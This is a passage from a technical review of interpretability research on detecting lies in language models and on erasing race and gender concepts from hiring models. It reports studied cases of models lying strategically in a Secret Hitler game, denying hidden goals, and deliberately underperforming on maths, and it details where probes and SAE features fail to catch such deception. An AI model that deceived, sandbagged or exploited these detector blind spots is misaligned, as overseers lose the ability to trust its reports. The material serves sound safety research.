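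Across ten test sets, the probe with the default instructions averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797. Some of this gain must be luck, because each choice was made by comparing 23 probes on the test data. However, experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of it is achievable if the auditor knows the type of deception in advance. For lies about known facts under pressure, the default probe scored 0.374 and the probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Even the matched probe is some way below the scores in the original paper.

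In July 2026, 19 teams took part in a contest to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, one of the competing research groups, later tested five of its linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each probe worked very well on at least one dataset but scored significantly below chance on at least one other. The group's contest entry relied mostly on a second language model that read the conversation. The entry's average score was 0.926 without access to the internals of the model being tested and 0.945 with access.

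### Fine-tuned detectors and doubtful labels

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026, reports a negative result for a different kind of detector. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied, instead of training a small classifier on activations. They trained the models on half of the available lie types and tested them on the other half.

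On the types of deception in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it stayed around 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Hopkins and colleagues suspect the same mechanism as in the made-up roleplay example above. Their detectors transferred between similar settings. Training on a model's denials that it could handle ASCII text helped to detect deliberate losing at chess, where the model also claims to be less able than it is, but training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay.

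The labels may be part of the problem. A statement is a lie only if it is false and the model knows it is false. To establish what the model knew, Hopkins and colleagues asked each question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and other background, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

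Sycophancy was among the worst cases. The original rule counted an answer as sycophantic if it moved towards the user's opinion, but some answers change by chance. Suppose adding an opinion changes 130 answers out of 1,000, with 80 moving towards the user and 50 away. If chance changes go both ways equally often, the rule mislabels about 50 of the 80. An auditor who only wants the rate of sycophancy can subtract 50 from 80, as with the neutral edits in a paired test. But training a detector requires labels for individual answers, and nobody knows which 30 were sycophantic. For "self-sycophancy", in which a model favours its own earlier statements, 46% of the labels were unstable.

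Random label errors also limit a detector's score. If a random quarter of the labels in a balanced test set were wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.75. The fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 on familiar types, so the final labels can't have had that many random errors. They could still be consistently wrong. If every change of answer is labeled a lie, a detector can score well by learning to spot changes of answer.

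Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a lie. A model playing a press officer may not hold the belief it stated under neutral questioning, in which case contradicting that statement isn't a lie. EleutherAI gives an example that Liars' Bench counts as deceptive even though it couldn't mislead anyone. The model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

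Even accurate labels don't guarantee that a detector responds to lying. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly in all five attempts and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired all 120 with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is a lie only for the first 60. Three language models that saw only the text separated the two sets with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They apparently judged how hard each question was, because whether a judge model could answer the question predicted the label even better (AUROC 0.82). A probe could use difficulty in the same way, so the lies and honest answers in a test set should involve equally hard questions.

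### Models that believe the opposite of what they say

Researchers often test detectors on "model organisms", models they train to misbehave. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. A probe that detects no lying in such a model may therefore be correct.

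Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some secretly assume that the user is a woman (or a man), some invent academic citations, and some do badly at maths on purpose when the question is in English. Each one mentions the secret in its written reasoning and denies it in its answer. To check that the belief went beyond the training examples, they set tasks that depend on it indirectly. For example, a model that assumes the user is a woman should use "allée", not "allé", when it translates "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French. Models built from the older Qwen showed the intended assumption in 60% of such tests, and those built from the newer one did so in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar problems.

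The table compares three detectors on these models and on ordinary Qwen models prompted to lie. One replicates the instruction-pair probe. Another probes the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?" The third uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions instead of activations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so chance is 0.5.

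| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes kept an AUROC of 0.75, meaning they scored a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time. The instruction-pair probe's accuracy collapsed because its threshold was set on ordinary chats and was wrong for these models. An auditor could correct the threshold using a few labelled lies from the model being audited, but would have little need for the probe if those were already available.

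When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it into the model, the instruction-pair probe was still near chance, but the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. Fine-tuning therefore seems to explain only the "did you lie?" probe's failure on the fine-tuned model.

A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest on the trained models, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies that showed up in that reasoning. They acknowledge a circularity that is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Every verified lie is therefore one that some method can detect. They concluded that no current detector could support a confident claim about what a model believes, although one might contribute to a wider audit.

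They also suggested that probes reading more than one layer might do better, and one did within four months. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model had reason to know was false. Most of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so labeling them doesn't require guessing what the model believes. The strongest probe in the paper is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. For a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", the researchers can insert "Yes" and then "No" as the answer and use the difference between the probe's two scores, which cancels what the rest of the conversation contributes to both scores.

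In their hidden-goal setting, Cooney and colleagues had two trained models deny having the same goal, though only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold fixed beforehand on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

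This overturns the conclusion that activations reveal little about trained lies. It is also consistent with a diffuse signal, since a probe that pools over layers and words can use evidence too weak to find in any one place, although the larger training set may have contributed as much as the pooling. The probe might partly respond to a familiar topic rather than to deception, because only one of the two models had been exposed to the goal in training. This is less likely because the researchers didn't train the probe on these models. A good control would be a model that knows the goal well from training but doesn't have it.

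### Detecting is not controlling

Researchers can try to stop a behaviour by adding or removing the direction that detects it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) show that this can fail badly, although they studied hallucination rather than deception. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

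Adding the difference-in-means direction made the model refuse less often, although it was meant to increase refusals. Removing another detection direction at the last layer had almost no effect on the predicted next word. The direction that does produce refusals, built from the output weights of words like "No" and "cannot", had a cosine of only 0.12 with that detection direction, compared with the roughly 0.02 typically expected for unrelated directions.

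The removal test covers only the final step from activations to words, so earlier layers may still have used the signal. A low cosine isn't decisive either. The two detection directions had a cosine of 0.11 with each other, yet both separated the entities almost perfectly. The interview model shows how this can happen, since a probe on the first 100 features is exactly perpendicular to a probe on the other 100, and each reaches 0.76. When a concept is spread across many features, there is no single "deception direction" to use for comparison. Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine could predict which behaviours are steerable and concluded that it couldn't.

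The detection signal was spread across the network. The difference between invented and real entities added up to about 50 units along the detection direction, and each of the last eight layers contributed roughly 5 to 7 of them.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a similar split for deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to deceive (instructed deception), while others only gave it an incentive (spontaneous deception). Probes that read the response worked well even across the two kinds. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, and the best transfer in the other direction scored 0.918. But at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, a probe for spontaneous deception scored only 0.604.

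Yet directions from that token worked best for steering. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of the model's spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, and subtracting the spontaneous direction turned 86%. An auditor who used probe accuracy to decide where to intervene would have picked the wrong place. But random directions also turned 35% of the fabrications into honest answers, so a large part of the raw effect is unrelated to deception. The sample was small (the percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 of 29 fabrications), and the study covers only one model.

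### Silent features in the Secret Agenda study

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders are meant to provide features with readable labels, such as "deception". DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues tested whether such features respond when a model lies in *The Secret Agenda* (2025). They adapted the party game *Secret Hitler*, in which players conceal which side they are on. The model secretly leads the minority faction, other players demand to know its allegiance, and it wins if they elect it. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

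In Gemma 2, features with labels like "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, about secrecy, activated reliably. DeLeeuw and colleagues then turned up or down more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B with labels related to deception, identity or scheming. The model kept lying about its faction, although the same tool easily suppressed talk of bananas.

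There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together as strongly as possible sometimes stopped the lying, but also badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a feature labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions. A feature about people falling for tricks could make the model lie where it otherwise hadn't.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success in a separate experiment that used all the SAE features together, without relying on labels. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama 70B and compared the SAE activations from prompts where it made the trade with those from prompts where it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. The researchers suggest that strategic deception may come from "distributed computations not yet detectable at the feature level", or that the labels are inadequate.

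The labelled features' failure to activate is weak evidence for distributed computation. A label describes the texts that activate a feature, and a feature that activates on texts about betrayal may not activate when the model betrays someone. The feature for linking words also suggests that the labels are bad, since it affected honesty but had a label that no one looking for deception would search for. DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly chose features by label, so they could have missed a single strong deception feature with an odd name.

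Diffuse influence would make steering fail. If 200 features each carried 0.005 of the effect, suppressing any one of them would achieve nothing. But suppressing 100 irrelevant features one at a time, or only one of two redundant features, would also achieve nothing. Steering three features together sometimes worked, but a model that can barely form sentences may stop lying only because it has stopped playing the game. Separating these possibilities would require the tests described earlier for a list with no strong feature, such as moving all the features at once and then only the strongest few, whatever their labels.

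Small samples add to the uncertainty. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 games per model and describe the steering results as preliminary. In the insider-trading experiment, they ranked about 65,000 features on 149 prompts. If that many features were independent and none were related to the response, the largest difference would still typically exceed four standard errors by chance. They also show clusters in a plot but don't report a classifier's score on new prompts, which would be stronger evidence.

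The bigger problem is that the successful experiment compared making a trade with refusing to make one, rather than lying with honesty. The features that differed most had labels like "financial trading transactions", "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", which is what we'd expect if the prompts that led to a trade contained more trading language. The two experiments also differ in task and method, so comparing them doesn't show that pooled features can detect deception where single features can't.

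Moustafa and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training probes on the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B and on SAE features of the same activations. They expected the SAE to isolate deception more cleanly, but the two kinds of probe performed similarly, so the SAE doesn't seem to contain a clean deception feature that the raw activations obscure. Otherwise, we can infer little from this result about how many features are involved, because a probe on thousands of SAE features can combine them just as a probe on raw activations combines its inputs. For sycophancy, *A Few Bad Neurons* had found an advantage for a handful of SAE features.

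Limiting the number of features a probe can use would be more informative. In the interview model, a probe on one feature scores 0.53, on 20 features 0.62, on 100 features 0.76 and on all 200 features 0.84. If a single strong feature carried the concept, the one-feature probe would already score 0.84. The same measurements for deception would show how widely the information is spread across features, and removing the same groups of features would show how much of that information the model uses.

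## Removing a whole concept: race and gender in hiring decisions

Removing features group by group requires ranking them, and the ranking is unreliable when every feature contributes almost nothing. An auditor can avoid ranking by removing the whole concept. A single edit can then cover all 200 weak features, as with the probe's direction in the interview model.

### One direction through 200 features

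Write an applicant's features as a vector h of 200 numbers. Moving the applicant from one group to the other adds

d = (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1)

to h. The length of d is 0.1 × √200 = 1.41. Now replace the original axes with 200 new perpendicular ones, the first of which points along d. On that axis the groups differ by 1.41 standard deviations, and the model's weight is 0.05 × √200 = 0.71. On the other 199 axes the groups don't differ and the weights are zero. These are the numbers of the comparison model with one strong feature. The two columns of the earlier table are therefore the same model in two coordinate systems, and the effective number of features is 200 in one system and 1 in the other.

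A concept with two values always has such a direction, because the difference between two averages is a single vector. (Four racial groups have four averages, which need up to three directions.) An auditor who reports that a model "represents gender as a direction" has therefore reported very little unless they also show that later computation responds to movement along that direction. It does not respond in the version of the interview model with half its weights reversed.

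Some coordinates are still better justified than others. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so neurons are separate units in the network's computation. The residual stream has no comparable axes, since later layers take weighted sums of its components as input.

### The dispute over neurons

Neurons with several unrelated meanings are usually explained by superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working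 hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

Other work supports the same conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that perceptron neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

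A neuron can have one clear function and still be one of hundreds that carry a concept. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. That still left 320 of the 4,096 neurons tested in each layer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per word or word piece rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

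Influence can be both diffuse and readable. An auditor who reports an effective number of features should state the units, because "about 200 neurons" and "one direction" may describe the same dependence.

### Projection and linear erasure

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is a difference of means. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two groups, then

u = (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀|

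Projecting this direction out, as an auditor would a probe's direction, gives both groups the same average activation. It can also push activations far from their normal range. Suppose the groups average 9 and 11 along u. Projection sets everyone to 0, a value that the later layers may never have encountered. Affine concept editing uses the midpoint instead:

h′ = h − (u · h − b)u, with b = ½(u · μ₁ + u · μ₀)

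In this example, b is 10, whereas plain projection amounts to setting b to 0.

Both edits depend on an accurate estimate of u. With 100 unrelated applicants per group, the estimated direction in the interview model is so noisy that removing it leaves about 0.67 of the concept's original effect of 1.0. With 1,000 per group, about 0.17 remains. Matched copies of the same application avoid this noise, because everything except the concept cancels when the auditor subtracts one copy from the other. In this simple model, a single pair gives the exact direction.

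*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which takes the direction from a classifier. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out its weight vector, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. After m + 1 rounds the combined edit is

P = P_m … P₁P₀, where each P_i = I − w_iw_iᵀ

and w_i is the i-th classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1. One round is usually insufficient. Suppose two features have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, and the concept raises only the first, by 1. The best classifier subtracts half the second feature from the first, which cancels some of the shared variation. Projecting out that combination leaves part of the gap between the groups.

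| Edit | What it does | AUROC of the best linear probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.79 |
| INLP, one round | deletes "first minus half the second" | 0.61 |
| Difference of means | deletes the first feature | 0.50 |
| LEACE | replaces the first feature with half the second, plus a constant | 0.50 |

A second round of INLP would remove what remains of the concept here, but it would also delete everything else that was left. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes the same problem at scale, where repeated projections shrink the representation until it reaches zero. The paper instead proposes following the gradients of a nonlinear classifier. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed other relationships between words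 less. But INLP did better on a standard test of biased word associations.

The last row of the table uses *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. Its formula, in the form given by *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), is

h′ = h − Σ^½ P Σ^(+½) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance of the activations. The factor Σ^(+½) whitens the activations, meaning that it rescales them until every direction has the same variance and none correlate. P picks out the part that varies with the concept, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, P covers at most one direction, and with d = μ₁ − μ₀ the formula reduces to

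h′ = h − d × [dᵀΣ⁺(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁺d]

LEACE thus measures the concept with the best classifier's weights but corrects the activations along the difference of means. In the two-feature example, this keeps whatever the second feature predicts about the first. Among all linear edits of this kind that leave a linear classifier no information about the concept, LEACE changes the activations least in expected squared distance.

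If the auditor knows each applicant's group when editing, an even smaller change is enough. The "oracle" version of LEACE subtracts the group's average deviation, which in the interview model moves every feature by 0.05, up in one group and down in the other. Adler and colleagues' procedure makes a similar change to the columns of a lender's table.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes one variant, SPLINCE, that also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another, RLACE, that treats erasure as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and an edit of limited rank chosen to prevent that recovery.

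None of these methods consults the model's decisions, so they remove a concept just as readily where it has no effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a subspace R by intervening. It takes a target application t and a source application s with a different name, and replaces only the part of the target's activation that lies in R:

H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s)

where P projects onto R and P⊥ onto everything perpendicular to it. The search adjusts R until the edited run gives the decision that the model would give if someone had swapped the name in the text. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the two decisions match.

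### Bias that appears with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used affine concept editing on language models that screened applicants for information technology jobs. They started with 120 real résumés, dropped nine very long ones, and varied the names and pronouns on the rest to indicate Black and white men and women. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, from a one-line legal reminder to a long statement about fair hiring.

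With a simple prompt, the models treated candidates almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's location and text about company culture from the employer's careers page. With Meta as the employer, Mistral Small's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to almost 12 percentage points. With individual instructions, the gap reached 15 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points under the same conditions.

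Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The diversity language on Meta's page alone does not explain this, because deleting it left gaps of similar size in the three proprietary models, and a prompt about Palantir in Texas also produced gaps. Asking for a short explanation before the answer reduced the racial gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants brought it back.

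In the conditions with a significant bias, neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the candidate's identity did. None of those explanations mentioned the candidate's race or gender either, though some of the decisions would presumably have changed after any small edit. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable government experience, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly citing his government and military background.

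### Editing race and gender out of the activations

Karvonen and Marks built their directions without any of these résumés. They used 116 short scenarios, written by a language model for an earlier study, about decisions such as hiring and credit. At each layer they averaged the activations for each group, subtracted, divided every entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation to the midpoint for both attributes:

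v′ = v − (v · u_race − b_race)u_race − (v · u_gender − b_gender)u_gender

They did this at every layer and every position in the text. The table shows the models' invitation rate for Black candidates minus their rate for white candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the models invited white candidates more often.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta's details | Meta's details, after editing |
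|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

Across the tests, the average remaining bias was typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. Gender bias was slightly harder to remove, with Mistral's preference for women falling from 6.8 to 2.4 points. Under individual instructions, up to 5.4 points of bias remained. The published error bars assume the four instructions are independent samples, but all four used the same résumés, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

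In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line to each résumé saying that the applicant was active in a particular college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities but predominantly white. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After editing with the directions from the scenarios, they favoured applicants from the predominantly white colleges by 2.2 and 1.0 points respectively. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige and region. But a direction built from explicit cues to race would be unlikely to cancel a preference unrelated to what those cues convey.

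The edit affected more than bias. The table gives its side effects in percentage points, with general ability measured on the MMLU exam questions.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Acceptance rate, simple prompt | Acceptance rate, Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | −1.4 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | −0.7 | +13.5 |

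Plain projection to zero was worse. In early trials it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks emphasise the small changes with the simple prompt and attribute the larger ones in the last column mainly to correcting bias. Bias correction can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, the model accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. An edit that only placed everyone midway between the groups should have produced a rate between those two, but the model accepted 67% of both. Acceptance rose similarly, from 59% to 74%, with General Motors as the employer and a demand for the top 10%. The edit therefore also changed something that makes this model stricter or more lenient with all candidates.

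The experiment provides little evidence about how many features carry race. Karvonen and Marks looked at which SAE features most affected the decision, and found hints that more of these were related to race and gender in the models that later proved more biased. They drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. The edit worked without this information, whereas Shan and Mueller had to choose which SAE features to ablate.

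### Race subspaces that transfer poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with DAS on two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They generated profiles for university admissions and for hiring, gave each profile Asian, Black, Latino and white names, and calculated

BiasScore = 100 × average over profiles of the standard deviation of the four decisions

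with yes as 1 and no as 0. The score is 0 if every profile gets the same decision under all four names and 50 if every profile splits two against two. Gemma's score of 13.54 for admissions means that the name changed the decision for somewhere between 27% and 31% of profiles. The score has no baseline for swaps between names from the same group, so it overstates the part due to race.

Instructions not to discriminate were no remedy. One raised Gemma's score to 19.60, and several made it reject everybody.

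The best subspaces had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072. In Gemma, interchange intervention accuracy reached 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring, against about 50% by chance. Nguyen and Tan then either replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races, or projected the subspace out. They compared this with projecting out 500 random dimensions.

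| Gemma 2B | BiasScore, admissions | Acceptance rate | BiasScore, hiring | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.54 | 55% | 8.55 | 64% |
| Average within the race subspace | 5.75 | 60% | 5.31 | 67% |
| Project out the race subspace | 2.60 | 63% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Project out a random subspace | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

The random edit has a perfect bias score because the model rejected everyone, which is a good reason to always report the acceptance rate with a bias measure. Averaging gave more usable results but overshot for admissions, where white applicants went from leading Black applicants by 12 points to trailing them by 5. In Llama's hiring decisions, averaging raised the bias score from 26.79 to 37.84, and Asian applicants went from 33 points ahead of white applicants to 65 points behind.

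Nguyen and Tan tested whether Gemma's subspace from the free-text admissions prompt transfers to other settings. The numbers in brackets are changes in the acceptance rate, in percentage points.

| New setting | No edit | Average within the race subspace | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4) | 3.95 (+6) |
| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37) | 6.52 (+23) |
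| Race stated in the profile | 22.32 | 4.83 (+21) | 23.03 (−5) |

Nguyen and Tan count the first row as a success, but the random subspace produced most of the same reduction. In the second row, the edited model accepted only about 4% of applicants, so any gap had to be small. In the third, averaging the entire activation did about as well as averaging the race subspace. Transfer worked in only one direction. A subspace learned from bulleted lists cut the bias in free text from 10.94 to 6.44 with hardly any change in acceptance.

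It is hard to say why Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred so much better, because the two studies differ in so many ways. They used models of different sizes and different numbers of racial groups. Karvonen and Marks edited one direction at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of directions at one layer and only at the last position. The size of the subspace is a plausible cause. Differences between the averages of four groups need at most three directions. A 500-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space has about 774,000 adjustable numbers, and Nguyen and Tan fitted it to 2,000 pairs of prompts in one format. Such a flexible search can find directions that change the answer in that format, whether or not they represent race in other prompts.

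### From "removal ended the bias" to "the decision depended on race"

A paired test can establish, without using the model's activations, that changing a name changes the decision. Even if an edit to the activations then closes the gap, the name's effect may not travel along the edited direction, and that direction may not represent race.

A difference of means contains everything on which the two sets of texts differ. Suppose that in the interview model the names convey both race and social class, and that race contributes 0.06 and class 0.04 to the shift of 0.1 in each feature. Removing the direction then eliminates both effects, and the result would look the same if class had contributed all of it. The auditor can estimate a separate class direction c, of length 1, from names that differ in class but not in race, and remove only the part of the race difference that is perpendicular to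 it:

d′ = d − (d · c)c

If removing d′ still closes the gap, class is an unlikely explanation. When the two directions coincide, as they do in this example, d′ is zero, so the auditor can't use the activations to separate them and has to rely on different cues in the text.

The edit may also close the gap by damaging the model. Suppose a model accepts half its applicants, and the edit replaces 80% of its decisions with coin tosses. A 10-point gap would shrink to 2 points, but the overall acceptance rate would stay at 50%, so checking that rate wouldn't reveal the damage. A better check is whether the edited model still ranks applicants within each group in much the same order as before.

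Linear erasure can also leave a trace of the concept for later layers to use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasure over the whole population from erasure within each level of the task. For example, a feature might be higher for women among qualified applicants and lower for women among unqualified ones. If the differences cancel overall, LEACE has nothing to remove, but a model that also represents who is qualified can still recover gender from the feature. Bias that survives an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't depend on the concept. Eliminating the bias on one set of prompts also doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone. Shone and Dunlap found a related problem with "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) appeared to hide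 the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Controls for a removal experiment

These controls address the alternative explanations:

| Control | If the direction carries the concept's effect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Edits of equal size along random directions | the gap remains | the gap closes |
| Removal of an unrelated concept, such as the applicant's field | the gap remains | the gap closes |
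| The same edit on a task without bias | decisions and rankings barely change | acceptance rates or rankings shift |
| New prompts and new cues for the concept | the gap closes there too | the edit works only in the original format |
| A fresh probe after the edit | it performs at chance | it recovers the concept |
| Only the component along the direction, taken from the concept-changed copy | it reproduces the effect of the paired test | the decisions stay the same |

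"Equal size" needs care. Activations in real networks vary far more along some directions than others, so deleting a random direction may hardly move them, and it is no surprise when such a small edit does nothing. The auditor can instead give every activation the same displacement as the real edit, but along a random direction r of length 1:

h′ = h − (u · h − b)r

In the interview model, this control typically changes the concept's effect by only about 0.07, while the real edit eliminates the effect. For a subspace, the control must have the same number of dimensions. A random set of 500 of the 2,048 dimensions contains on average 24% of the squared length of any given direction, which helps explain why projecting out that many did so much harm to Gemma.

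Removing any real concept could shrink the gap by disturbing the model's decisions, since the directions along which real concepts vary may affect its answers more than random directions do. Removing an unrelated concept tests for this, which removing random directions can't do.

Fresh probes need new training data, and at least one should be nonlinear, because linear erasure makes most linear probes fail by construction. Suppose a feature is always 0 in one group, while in the other it is 1 for three-quarters of applicants and −3 for the rest. The feature averages 0 in both groups, so logistic regression gives it no weight. But ranking applicants by its raw value yields an AUROC of 0.75, and a small decision tree would separate the groups perfectly.

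Karvonen and Marks tested unbiased prompts, new employers and a new cue for race, so their result is unlikely to be an accident of particular prompts. They did not report results for random directions, an unrelated concept or a newly trained probe. The probe would be particularly useful because their scaling step can leave part of a concept in place. Suppose a concept raises two features by 1 each, and their standard deviations are 1 and 3. The scaled direction gives more weight to the first feature, so an edit along it overcorrects that feature by 0.2 and leaves 0.6 of the shift in the second, where a linear probe could still detect the concept. Nguyen and Tan did test random subspaces, and without that comparison the transfer from admissions to hiring would have looked much more convincing.
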